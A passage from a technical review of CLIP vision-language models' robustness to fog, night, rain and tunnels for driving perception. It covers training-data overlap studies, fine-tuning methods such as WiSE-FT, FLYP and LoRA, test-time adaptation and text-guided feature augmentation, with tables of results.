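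Captions may still help a little. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared CLIP models with label-trained classifiers in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), using mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. More varied mixtures made both kinds of model more robust, but CLIP stayed ahead throughout. The researchers suggest richer captions could be the reason. If so, the benefit came from the photographs' captions, because the other images had only template captions such as "an image of a dog".

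Dataset size alone doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Taori and colleagues found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Tu and colleagues later found the same pattern for individual visual factors such as shape and pose. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed one trend, while models trained on OpenAI's dataset followed another. The LAION models were more robust to unusual shapes, while the OpenAI models were more robust to unusual backgrounds and poses.

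*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same design but different training data, and found that more data brought little benefit without quality control. Its tests included images altered to fool the models, so the results are weak evidence about weather.

But a larger dataset can still help when effective robustness stays the same, because it raises accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on shifted images normally rises too.

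### Removing the pictures that resemble the test

If CLIP recognises sketches only because it has seen nearly identical ones, removing those should ruin its accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tried this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with about 200 million LAION pictures, after removing near-duplicates, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch $t$, they measured its similarity $s$ to the closest ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was closer:

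$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

Similarity here is the cosine between CLIP image embeddings. The deletion removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total, and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Close resemblance therefore explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage, although it matters for individual images. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

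The deletion left many other sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, for example, the deletion removed similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed the whole category of non-photographic images in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. On stricter settings, the classifiers identified 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and discarded uncertain images. The researchers then trained CLIP models on equally large sets with different contents.

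| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger sets. The two experiments are compatible because at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 deletion were renditions, which was apparently enough for CLIP to learn how drawings depict things.

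For weather, the results on photographs matter more. On test photographs with odd viewpoints or deliberately difficult subjects, the model trained only on photographs did as well as the one trained on random LAION images. Drawings in the training data therefore contribute little to robustness on photographs. Photographs of foggy streets presumably stayed in the photographs-only set, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them.

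Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other kinds of image if a classifier can learn to identify them. Fog would be harder to identify than drawings because it shades gradually into haze, but night photographs should be fairly easy. Training each model took only several days on one machine with four or eight processors.

### The overlap analysis with CLIP's own data

Wang and colleagues suspected that overlap between training and test images made CLIP look robust on natural shifts. To check, they removed test images whose CLIP embeddings were very close to those of images in YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection that stood in for OpenAI's private data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs have artificial painted textures. They concluded that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's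 robustness on natural shifts.

This is weaker evidence than retraining. Wang and colleagues criticise OpenAI's overlap check for assuming that overlapping test images are otherwise like the rest, but their own comparison has much the same problem. If the deleted pictures were easier than the rest, removing them would lower accuracy even for a model that had never been trained on Flickr images.

They also suspect that CLIP does poorly on artificial corruptions, such as simulated fog and snow, because its training data lack such pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in *LAION-C* (2025). They searched LAION for the names of the standard corruptions and related terms and easily found similar pictures, including for weather. They also compared image embeddings statistically and found that the standard corrupted pictures were closer to LAION (a distance of about 40) than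 a new set of deliberately strange distortions was (about 70). They conclude that web-trained models have already seen the standard corruptions, so these are no longer a fair test of unfamiliar conditions.

Neither side has counted the relevant pictures in the training data. A search that turns up some foggy photographs shows that they exist, but not whether there are a thousand or ten million. The embedding distance compares whole collections, so it can't show that fog in particular is common. Real and simulated weather also differ. LAION surely contains many photographs of snow, but training on winter landscapes may be poor preparation for the standard snow corruption, which adds artificial flakes to a finished photograph.

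The studies also tested different models. Many of the models Li and colleagues tested were trained further on ImageNet after their web training, whereas Wang and colleagues used CLIP without further training. If a further-trained model scores well, either stage of training could be the reason.

### Does some experience of a condition help with all of it?

CLIP's training data surely includes some foggy photographs, but perhaps few of buses in fog. To recognize a bus in fog, the model may therefore have to combine what it learned about fog with what it learned about buses. Kempf and colleagues used sketches to study whether CLIP can make this kind of combination. They trained it on photographs of every category and varied which drawings they added. They then tested it on sketches from a fixed group of categories, with the model choosing from a longer list.

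| Drawings added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other categories on the list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of categories not on the list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of categories not on the list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

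Training on other styles alone closed about 43% of the gap between the worst-prepared and best-prepared models, and adding sketches of unrelated things raised that to 70%. By analogy, photographs taken at night, in snow and in rain might help a model somewhat with fog even if it had never seen fog.

Sketches of some categories on the list, however, did not help with the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model, having seen sketches of only a few categories in training, had learned that a new sketch probably shows one of them. Their finding that sketches of categories outside the list do help supports this. Fog could have a similar effect. If most foggy pictures on the web show bridges, forests and ships, the model could treat fog as evidence for those categories and mistake a foggy bus for one of them. The risk should be smaller when the list contains only road users, though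 fog could still bias the model towards whichever of them people photograph in fog most often.

CLIP could rarely recognise extremely simple drawings, made in a few seconds, if it hadn't seen their categories in that style during training. Its accuracy was 1.7% on those categories, compared with 50.7% on categories it had seen in that style. Half of the training captions for drawings named the style, and CLIP had placed the simple drawings in a separate region of its embedding space. Training with captions that left out the style brought the drawings closer to other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen categories didn't improve (it was 0.7%), so similar embeddings are not enough for CLIP to recognise them. Further analysis showed that the model still processed these drawings with partly different artificial neurons.

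### How much data does a concept need?

Accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues established this for 4,029 concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted a training example only when the caption contained the word and image-tagging software also recognised the concept in the picture. For the CLIP models they tested, the relationship was approximately

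$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f,$$

where $f$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its training data. Every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, $b$. If $b$ were 5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would add 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 90,000 examples.

Similarity between training and test images doesn't seem to explain the trend, since it remained after the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test images were removed. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions, where the mix of concepts was very different.

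More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, so rarity lowers scores less than it used to.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much a larger dataset would help with rare conditions. If foggy streets make up a constant share of web pictures, growing a dataset from 400 million to 10 billion pictures multiplies their number by 25. Since $\log_{10}25\approx1.4$, accuracy would rise by about 7 points if $b$ were 5. But the concepts in the study are mostly objects, scenes and activities, and nobody has shown that combinations such as "bus in fog" follow the same curve. Accuracy on these combinations could be higher than their frequency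 suggests, because the model also learns about buses and fog from separate pictures.

### What researchers have counted in web data

There seems to be no published count of fog, overcast skies, tunnels or dashboard views in LAION or DataComp. The closest figure is for night. *Nightshade* (2023), a study of attacks on image generators, examined the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with 600 million images. The word "night" appeared in 0.22% of the captions, or about 1.3 million, and the share rose to 1.69%, or about 10 million, when related concepts were included.

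These counts use only captions, some of which will describe nightclubs or nightdresses, and many photographs taken after dark will have captions that don't mention it. A reliable count would have to check the pictures too. Basu, Bahl and colleagues did this for place rather than weather in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026). They used a language model to work out the country from each caption, then a trained classifier to discard pictures that didn't show the object the caption named. For 20 common things such as houses and flags, 48% of the pictures whose country could be identified came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and only 3.8% from Africa. Researchers could count foggy roads with the same two steps. However, unmodified CLIP did poorly at detecting whether the object was present, so a count of weather would probably need a specially trained classifier as well.

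Datasets assembled from web searches give a rough idea of which weather pictures exist. Kattakinda and Feizi built *FOCUS* (2021) by searching for ten kinds of object in various settings and paying workers to label the weather in each photograph. Fog appears in 109 of the 1,761 ship pictures (6.2%), 103 of the 2,685 car pictures (3.8%) and 27 of the 1,115 truck pictures (2.4%). Another 301 of the car pictures were cloudy, and 956 were sunny. These can't be natural frequencies, because the searches deliberately asked for unusual settings, but trucks in fog were scarce even so.

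Tags can also be misleading. *Weather Classification* (2018) found fog photographs fairly easily on image-hosting sites, partly by searching for towns known for fog. Rain photographs were harder to find because many pictures tagged "rainy" showed drops on a window or indoor activities for a wet day.

### From web pictures to roads

People photograph fog mainly when it looks attractive, so web pictures of it probably show more hills, harbours and bridges than motorways. People also tend to mention fog in the caption, since it is often the reason they took the picture. Both habits could weaken CLIP on foggy roads, because the training data would contain few vehicles in fog, and captions that mention fog train CLIP to separate foggy pictures from clear ones.

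Overcast skies are probably the best-protected condition. Cloudy days are common in most places, and captions rarely mention an ordinary grey sky, which may even help. If a caption reads only "double-decker bus in Leeds", training teaches the model to match the picture to the bus and the city whether the sky is blue or grey, and distinguishing the two skies doesn't improve the match. The model would probably learn less about naming an overcast sky, but that matters little when the task is to find the bus. This is all inference from how the training works, though it agrees with the small losses in accuracy that mild changes of brightness and contrast cause.

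The caption counts show that there are many night pictures, but many of them are presumably of concerts, skylines and fireworks. Far fewer show an unlit pedestrian beside a road. The photographers also chose their moment and exposure, while a car camera records whatever is in front of it.

Viewpoint probably matters most for tunnels. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) reports that even web pictures of traffic differ markedly from those taken by self-driving cars in camera, perspective and choice of subject. Many web pictures of tunnels presumably show the entrance from outside, a railway platform or an empty walkway. Frames from inside a moving car may be rare, because drivers seldom publish single frames with captions. Counting captions that contain "tunnel" would be especially unreliable, since the word also appears in "wind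 tunnel" and "carpal tunnel".

Suppose one web picture in ten million shows the inside of a road tunnel through a windscreen. A dataset of 400 million pictures would then contain 40 such pictures, and a dataset of 10 billion would contain 1,000. By the logarithmic rule, this 25-fold growth would add as many points for tunnels as for cats, but tunnels would start from a far lower level.

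## Does fine-tuning on clear-weather driving data undo the robustness?

Fine-tuning can undo part of CLIP's robustness. In one well-known experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 10 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures by about 5. But in the driving studies that compared fine-tuned and frozen CLIP encoders, the fine-tuned ones did better in bad weather, mostly because a frozen encoder is poor at the tasks driving requires.

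### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning usually puts a new classifier with random weights on top of the image encoder and trains both together. At first nearly all the answers are wrong, so training makes large corrections to both the classifier and the encoder. The encoder's features may already have been good, but they change to suit the classifier's random starting weights.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this feature distortion and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear model. A miniature version shows how. Suppose the right answer is $y=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is a clue that varies in clear-day pictures and $x_2$ is a clue that is always zero in them and matters only in fog. The model computes

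$$\hat y=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ belong to the encoder and $v$ is the classifier. Pretraining has already found perfect features, $b_1=b_2=1$, so the right classifier is $v=1$. Training starts from $v=0$ and uses only clear pictures.

With a frozen encoder, $v$ rises to 1 and the model is right in fog too. If the encoder also trains, the clear pictures require only that $v\,b_1=1$. In very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

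$$\dot v\propto b_1(1-vb_1),\qquad \dot b_1\propto v(1-vb_1),\qquad \dot b_2=0.$$

The fog weight $b_2$ stays fixed because its clue is absent from the training data. The rates imply $v\dot v=b_1\dot b_1$, so $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Combining this with $vb_1=1$ gives $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The model is now perfect on clear pictures, but it gives the fog clue a weight of 0.79 instead of 1. If $v$ had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct, so the weights would not have changed.

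This suggests training the classifier alone until it fits, then training the whole model. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts, such as from sketches to photographs. Training only the classifier gave an average accuracy of 82.9% on familiar data and 66.2% on shifted data. Training the whole model at once gave 85.1% and 59.3%. Training the classifier first gave the highest accuracy on both, 85.7% and 68.9%. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early didn't solve the problem, even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point.

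The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In one collection of animal photographs, features changed more for familiar images than for shifted ones, as the theory predicted, but only by 13%. Training the classifier first had a clearer effect, making features change about 17 to 19 times less for both kinds of image.

The theory also holds only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On two test sets that closely resemble the training data, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the classifier-only method. None of the ten shifts tested was a change of weather.

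### A better starting point helps, but not completely

CLIP can classify images using the embeddings of the category descriptions as its classifier. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started fine-tuning from this classifier and the model still lost robustness, so starting from a random classifier can't be the only cause. The text-based classifier makes many more mistakes on ImageNet than a trained one, so fine-tuning still had many errors to correct by changing the encoder.

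The classifier that fine-tuning starts from still seems to matter a great deal. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on ImageNet, starting from a randomly initialized classifier, and averaged 48% accuracy on four shifted collections. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, quote 59% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. That run probably started from the text-based classifier, although other training settings may have differed.

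One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing it tenfold shifted ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy on shifted images by as much as 8 points. A developer who compared two driving models only on clear-day images could easily pick the one that does much worse in fog.

### Averaging the old and new weights

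Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, has two steps. They fine-tune the model as usual, then average each of its weights with the original value:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, the averaged weight is 0.40 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.46 with $\alpha=0.8$. The result is a single model of the same size, so it runs just as fast.

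The table shows results for a large CLIP model. The shifted datasets are sketches, artistic renditions, objects in odd positions, pictures chosen because an older network misclassified them, and a re-creation of ImageNet's test set.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted collections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the classifier trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Everything fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
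| Weights averaged, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on both tests. The reason is easiest to see when only the classifier has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model gives a foggy bus 27 for "bus" and 25 for "truck", while the fine-tuned model gives it 24 and 25. The averages are 25.5 and 25, so the answer is "bus", because the original model's 2-point margin outweighs the fine-tuned model's 1-point margin. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model typically has larger margins on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model has larger margins on ImageNet.

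There is no such simple argument for a whole network. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally produces one that performs badly. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models apparently works because the two stay close enough that accuracy remains high for every weighted average of them.

Weight averaging is less reliable when the original model is bad at the task. iWildCam, a collection of images from automatic wildlife cameras, is one of the few tests here that involve light, because its test cameras differ from its training cameras in background and illumination. On the new cameras, Morelli and colleagues report an F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, of 11.0 for zero-shot CLIP, 35.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.8 after equal averaging. Even the best value of $\alpha$ reached only 33.1. Wortsman and colleagues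 had found a gain of 6.2 points on the same collection, presumably with their larger CLIP model, so whether averaging helps may depend on the encoder.

Weight averaging is also harder to apply to driving, because zero-shot CLIP has no component that draws boxes or labels pixels, so that part of the network has no original weights to average with the new ones. Wortsman and colleagues tested only classification.

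### Fine-tuning with captions

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept CLIP's original training method instead. Their procedure, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a bus", and continues to train both encoders with the contrastive loss. The finished model classifies pictures using the same method as zero-shot CLIP.

Averaged over seven shifts, FLYP was 4.2 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and more than 1 point more accurate than training the classifier first. Using the captions and updating the text encoder with an ordinary classification loss did worse than FLYP, so those two changes alone don't explain the gain. Goyal and colleagues could not fully explain it either. When a batch contains two images of buses, FLYP's loss wrongly treats each image's caption as a mismatch for the other, but correcting this made the results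 worse.

Later comparisons are less favourable. Morelli and colleagues give these figures for CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, taking most of the numbers for established methods from earlier papers.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted collections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| Weight averaging | 81.7% | 64.4% |
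| Penalty on embedding movement | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Morelli and colleagues' method | 82.9% | 64.6% |

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) used a smaller encoder and found that FLYP did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both ImageNet (72.2% against 74.9%) and shifted images (55.3% against 56.6%). It used the same training schedule for every method, which may have suited FLYP badly, whereas Goyal and colleagues tuned the settings for each method. Goyal and colleagues also found that FLYP works even better when combined with weight averaging. FLYP therefore remains a reasonable choice for classification, but the claim that it should be the standard method has not held up well. It also needs one caption per picture, which suits a crop of a single vehicle better than a busy street.

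The penalty in the table is perhaps the most useful recent result, because it is so simple. It adds one term to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\lVert r-r_0\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the image's embedding in the model being trained, $r_0$ is its embedding in the original CLIP, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Morelli and colleagues' own method splits the embedding into thousands of recognisable features and penalises the model for switching on new ones. It is easier to interpret but only 0.1 points better on these shifts.

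Ordinary fine-tuning also rearranges the embeddings. It lowered their similarity to those of zero-shot CLIP to 0.40, on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same pictures in the same way. Weight averaging brought the similarity back to 0.83, and the penalty kept it at 1.00 after rounding. But staying close to the original model can hurt performance when the original is poor. On the new wildlife cameras, the penalised model scored 34.7, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

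### Training only small added modules

Another way to protect the encoder is to freeze it and train a small addition. Adapters are little networks inserted between its layers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+PQ .$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. When $P$ has 8 columns and $Q$ has 8 rows, the correction has 16,384 weights, or 1.6% as many. After training, the developer can add the correction to $W$, so the model runs as fast as before.

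Training only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* that models fine-tuned this way are often little more robust than the zero-shot model. In a preliminary test, they trained CLIP on sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. LoRA did better on these unfamiliar styles than an averaging method that updated the whole network, but none of the existing methods they tried matched zero-shot CLIP.

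They also found that several robust versions of LoRA did less well on the wildlife cameras, possibly because a low-rank update cannot change the model enough. Their method trains a changing random subset of the weights and pulls the others towards a running average of the weights from training so far, instead of towards the original CLIP. This is meant to keep some of the stability without tying the model to a poor starting point.

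### What happens on driving images

Unlike ImageNet classification, driving requires knowing where each object is, and CLIP learned to summarise whole pictures. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested CLIP as the encoder of BEVDet, a detector that combines several camera views into a map of the scene from above. They simulated fog, darkness and excessive brightness, each at three severities. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

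| Encoder and training | Clean | Fog | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.141 | 0.260 |
| CLIP, frozen | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| CLIP, everything trained at once | 0.361 | 0.274 | 0.132 | 0.280 |
| CLIP, detection part first, then everything | 0.371 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.294 |

Freezing CLIP gave the worst score in every condition. In the dark, the frozen encoder kept 29% of its clean score, while the standard encoder kept 40%. Fine-tuning therefore had little robustness to destroy in this task.

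Training the detection part first worked better than training everything at once, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. But most of the differences are only 0.01 to 0.02, reported without margins of error, and the score on clean images rose too, so the method may simply produce a better detector. The advantage grew when Xie and colleagues added corrupted images to the training data. The two-stage model then scored 0.353 in fog and 0.292 in the dark, against 0.315 and 0.237 for the model trained all at once. The added images had the same kinds of corruption as the test images, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar weather.

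Results are similar in real bad weather. In *Strong but simple*, Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP-based models on images from the video game GTA5 to assign a class to every pixel, then tested them on ACDC's real fog, night, rain and snow. The score, mIoU, divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages over the classes. A model with a frozen CLIP encoder scored 45.0%, and a fully fine-tuned one scored 51.5%. With EVA-02-CLIP, a later and stronger CLIP-type encoder, fine-tuning raised the score from 47.3% to 62.6%.

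This does not contradict the theory of feature distortion, which assumes that the pretrained features already suit the task, because frozen CLIP features are not good for outlining objects. Freezing only the early layers hurt performance badly, while freezing only the last ones did little harm. Hümmer and colleagues also trained the encoder at a tenth of the new part's learning rate, which probably gives some of the same protection as training the new part first. The supplement to *Strong but simple* reports that results depended strongly on the learning rate, and that raising it did more harm than lowering it. Such settings may help explain why Fahes and colleagues, whom Hümmer and colleagues set out to challenge, had found that fine-tuned CLIP did worse than an encoder trained on ImageNet.

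The closest test of this question fine-tunes models on Cityscapes, which shows streets in dry daytime conditions. Hümmer and colleagues' CLIP-based model dropped 11.7 points, from 85.0% on Cityscapes to 73.3% on ACDC. A widely used model with an ImageNet encoder dropped 22.2 points, from 80.8% to 58.6%. The CLIP-based model was nearly four times as large, so its advantage can't be credited to web training alone. But another large model, with an encoder pretrained to outline objects, dropped 22.3 points.

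When Hümmer and colleagues trained their model on ACDC itself, it reached 80.0%, at most about 7 points more than when they trained it on clear-weather images. Some of that gap must come from the change of country and camera rather than the weather.

The size of the fine-tuning dataset may also matter. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) found that models pretrained on the largest web collections can end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated ones if the fine-tuning dataset is small. Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images, yet the CLIP-based model kept its lead there. In object detection, the lead disappeared after training on BDD100K's 70,000 images. A detector with an ImageNet encoder scored 35.7 on ACDC and the CLIP-based one scored 34.5, probably because pretraining contributes less when there is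 so much task data.

A cautious approach, used in Rein, is to freeze a large encoder and train small modules between its layers. After training on Cityscapes, Rein scored 77.56% on the ACDC test set and Hümmer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model scored 77.91%. This difference is too small to show which approach is better, especially as the encoders may differ. Both did far better than the best earlier method in the comparison, which scored 69.55% even though it had used unlabelled ACDC images in training.

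Hümmer and colleagues also trained detectors on the clear-day images of the five-condition set. The scores are mAP50. G-NAS is an earlier method designed to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NAS, ImageNet encoder | 58.4 | 45.0 | 35.1 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-101 | 60.5 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 22.1 | 42.3 |
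| Fine-tuned EVA-02-CLIP | 56.6 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 26.6 | 41.8 |

Starting from CLIP helped in fog and rain but not on clear nights. Random colour changes to the training images may account for part of the gain. Fine-tuned CLIP still lost 18 points in fog and 38 on rainy nights, so a web-trained encoder reduces the effect of clear-day training but does not remove it.

None of these driving experiments reports a score for overcast skies or tunnels. Overcast skies are unlikely to be a large shift for a model trained on Cityscapes, because many of its images already show grey skies. Tunnels could be a much larger shift, and a model that lost what CLIP had learned about them could relearn little of it from ordinary driving footage.

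### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the unlabelled images it receives in use. Some methods leave CLIP's weights unchanged and build reference embeddings for each category from images the model has already classified. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two of these, TDA and PTA, on corrupted ImageNet photographs. In fog, CLIP's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.7% with TDA and 37.4% with PTA. Under changed brightness, it rose from 55.0% to 56.5% with TDA and 56.6% with PTA. These gains are small compared with the gap to clean images, on which the same type of encoder scores about 68%. TDA also lowered accuracy under one kind of image noise from 13.0% to 9.6%, perhaps because a model that is usually wrong builds its references from misclassified images.

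Other methods change the model's weights. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, gave the most consistent gains across 15 severe corruptions. Heavier updates helped little or made results worse. The tests used long runs of unrelated photographs, whereas consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical and conditions can change abruptly. At 100 km/h, a car passes through a 500-metre tunnel in 18 seconds, and adjustments made inside may be wrong for the daylight at the exit.

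## Can a description of the weather stand in for images of it?

Written descriptions of bad weather can replace images of it only to a small extent. In the most carefully analysed experiment, they raised the score of a detector trained on clear-day images by about 1 point in fog and 2 points on rainy nights. Detectors that use no descriptions but have a newer image encoder score about 20 points higher on the same test.

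### Turning words into directions

CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so subtracting the embedding of "a clear day" from that of "a foggy day" gives a direction from clear to foggy. If clear and foggy photographs differ in the same direction, a developer can move the embedding of a clear photograph that way and train a model on the result, without collecting foggy photographs.

One obstacle is that images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between the embeddings of photographs and those of their captions. The gap's average length was 1.18, which for embeddings of length 1 means a cosine similarity of $1-1.18^2/2\approx0.30$.

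The direction is still usable if the gap is the same in every condition. Let $x$ stand for the average image embedding in a condition, $y$ for the text embedding and $g$ for the gap. Then

$$x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}=(y_{\text{fog}}+g)-(y_{\text{clear}}+g)=y_{\text{fog}}-y_{\text{clear}},$$

and the gap cancels out.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the gap is nearly constant for averages but not for single pictures. The average gap for one category of object had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the overall average gap, compared with only 0.70 for a single picture's gap. By these figures, a single picture's gap has a shared part about 0.83 long and an individual part about 0.84 long. Two sentences with a similarity of 0.9 are only 0.45 apart, so the difference between two weather descriptions could easily be smaller than the individual part. Averaging over many pictures removes most of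 this individual variation, unless the variation depends on the weather. The study's categories were objects, so it doesn't settle whether the gap is constant across kinds of weather.

Zhang and colleagues also took a classifier trained on image embeddings and trained it further on written descriptions of the cases it got wrong. It then did better on images of those cases.

### How CLIP the Gap trains a detector

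A detector needs more than one embedding per picture, because it has to find where each object is. Vidit, Engilberge and Salzmann (2023), in *CLIP the Gap*, therefore translate the text direction into a change in the features inside the encoder, which still form a map of the picture. Their detector is Faster R-CNN with CLIP's ResNet-101 as its encoder. The method has five steps:

1. Write the descriptions. Vidit and colleagues took words for kinds of weather from a dictionary database, removed rare and loosely related ones, and kept "snow", "fog", "cloudy", "rain" and "stormy". Combining these with day, evening and night gives 15 descriptions, such as "an image taken on a stormy evening". The description of the training images is "an image taken during the day".
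2. Compute the directions. If $q_s$ is the embedding of the daytime description and $q_j$ that of bad-weather description $j$, the direction is $d_j=(q_j-q_s)/\lVert q_j-q_s\rVert$, which always has length 1.
3. Set the targets. Cut random crops from clear-day images. If a crop has the embedding $z$, its target for description $j$ is $z_j^*=z+d_j$.
4. Find the feature changes. The early layers turn a crop into a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell. For each description, search for one set of changes $A_j$ to this grid such that the later layers produce an embedding $\bar z_j$ close to the target.
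5. Train the detector. Average $A_j$ over the grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers. In half of the training batches, pick a description at random and add its numbers to every cell of the feature map. The boxes and labels stay the same.

The search in the fourth step minimises

$$\sum_{\text{crops}}\sum_j\Big[1-\cos(z_j^*,\bar z_j)+\lVert\bar z_j-z\rVert_1\Big].$$

The first part pulls the altered embedding towards the target. The second keeps it near the original to preserve the picture's content. The search runs for 1,000 steps and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Once trained, the detector processes pictures without adding anything to the features.

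### How much the descriptions add

Vidit and colleagues trained their detector on 19,395 clear-day images from the five-condition set and tested it on the other four conditions. They also added the detector's parts one at a time. The scores are mAP50.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet encoder | 48.1 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 32.0 |
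| CLIP encoder | 51.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| CLIP encoder, objects named by text similarity | 51.0 | 35.9 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 37.7 |
| The same, trained with weather descriptions | 51.3 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 |

The full method beats the baseline by 6.5 points in fog, but 5.5 of those come from starting with CLIP's weights. The descriptions add 0.8 points in fog, 1.0 on clear nights and at rainy dusk, and 2.0 on rainy nights. On clear nights, the full method does no better than the plain CLIP encoder. The list of descriptions may be part of the reason, because it pairs night only with bad weather.

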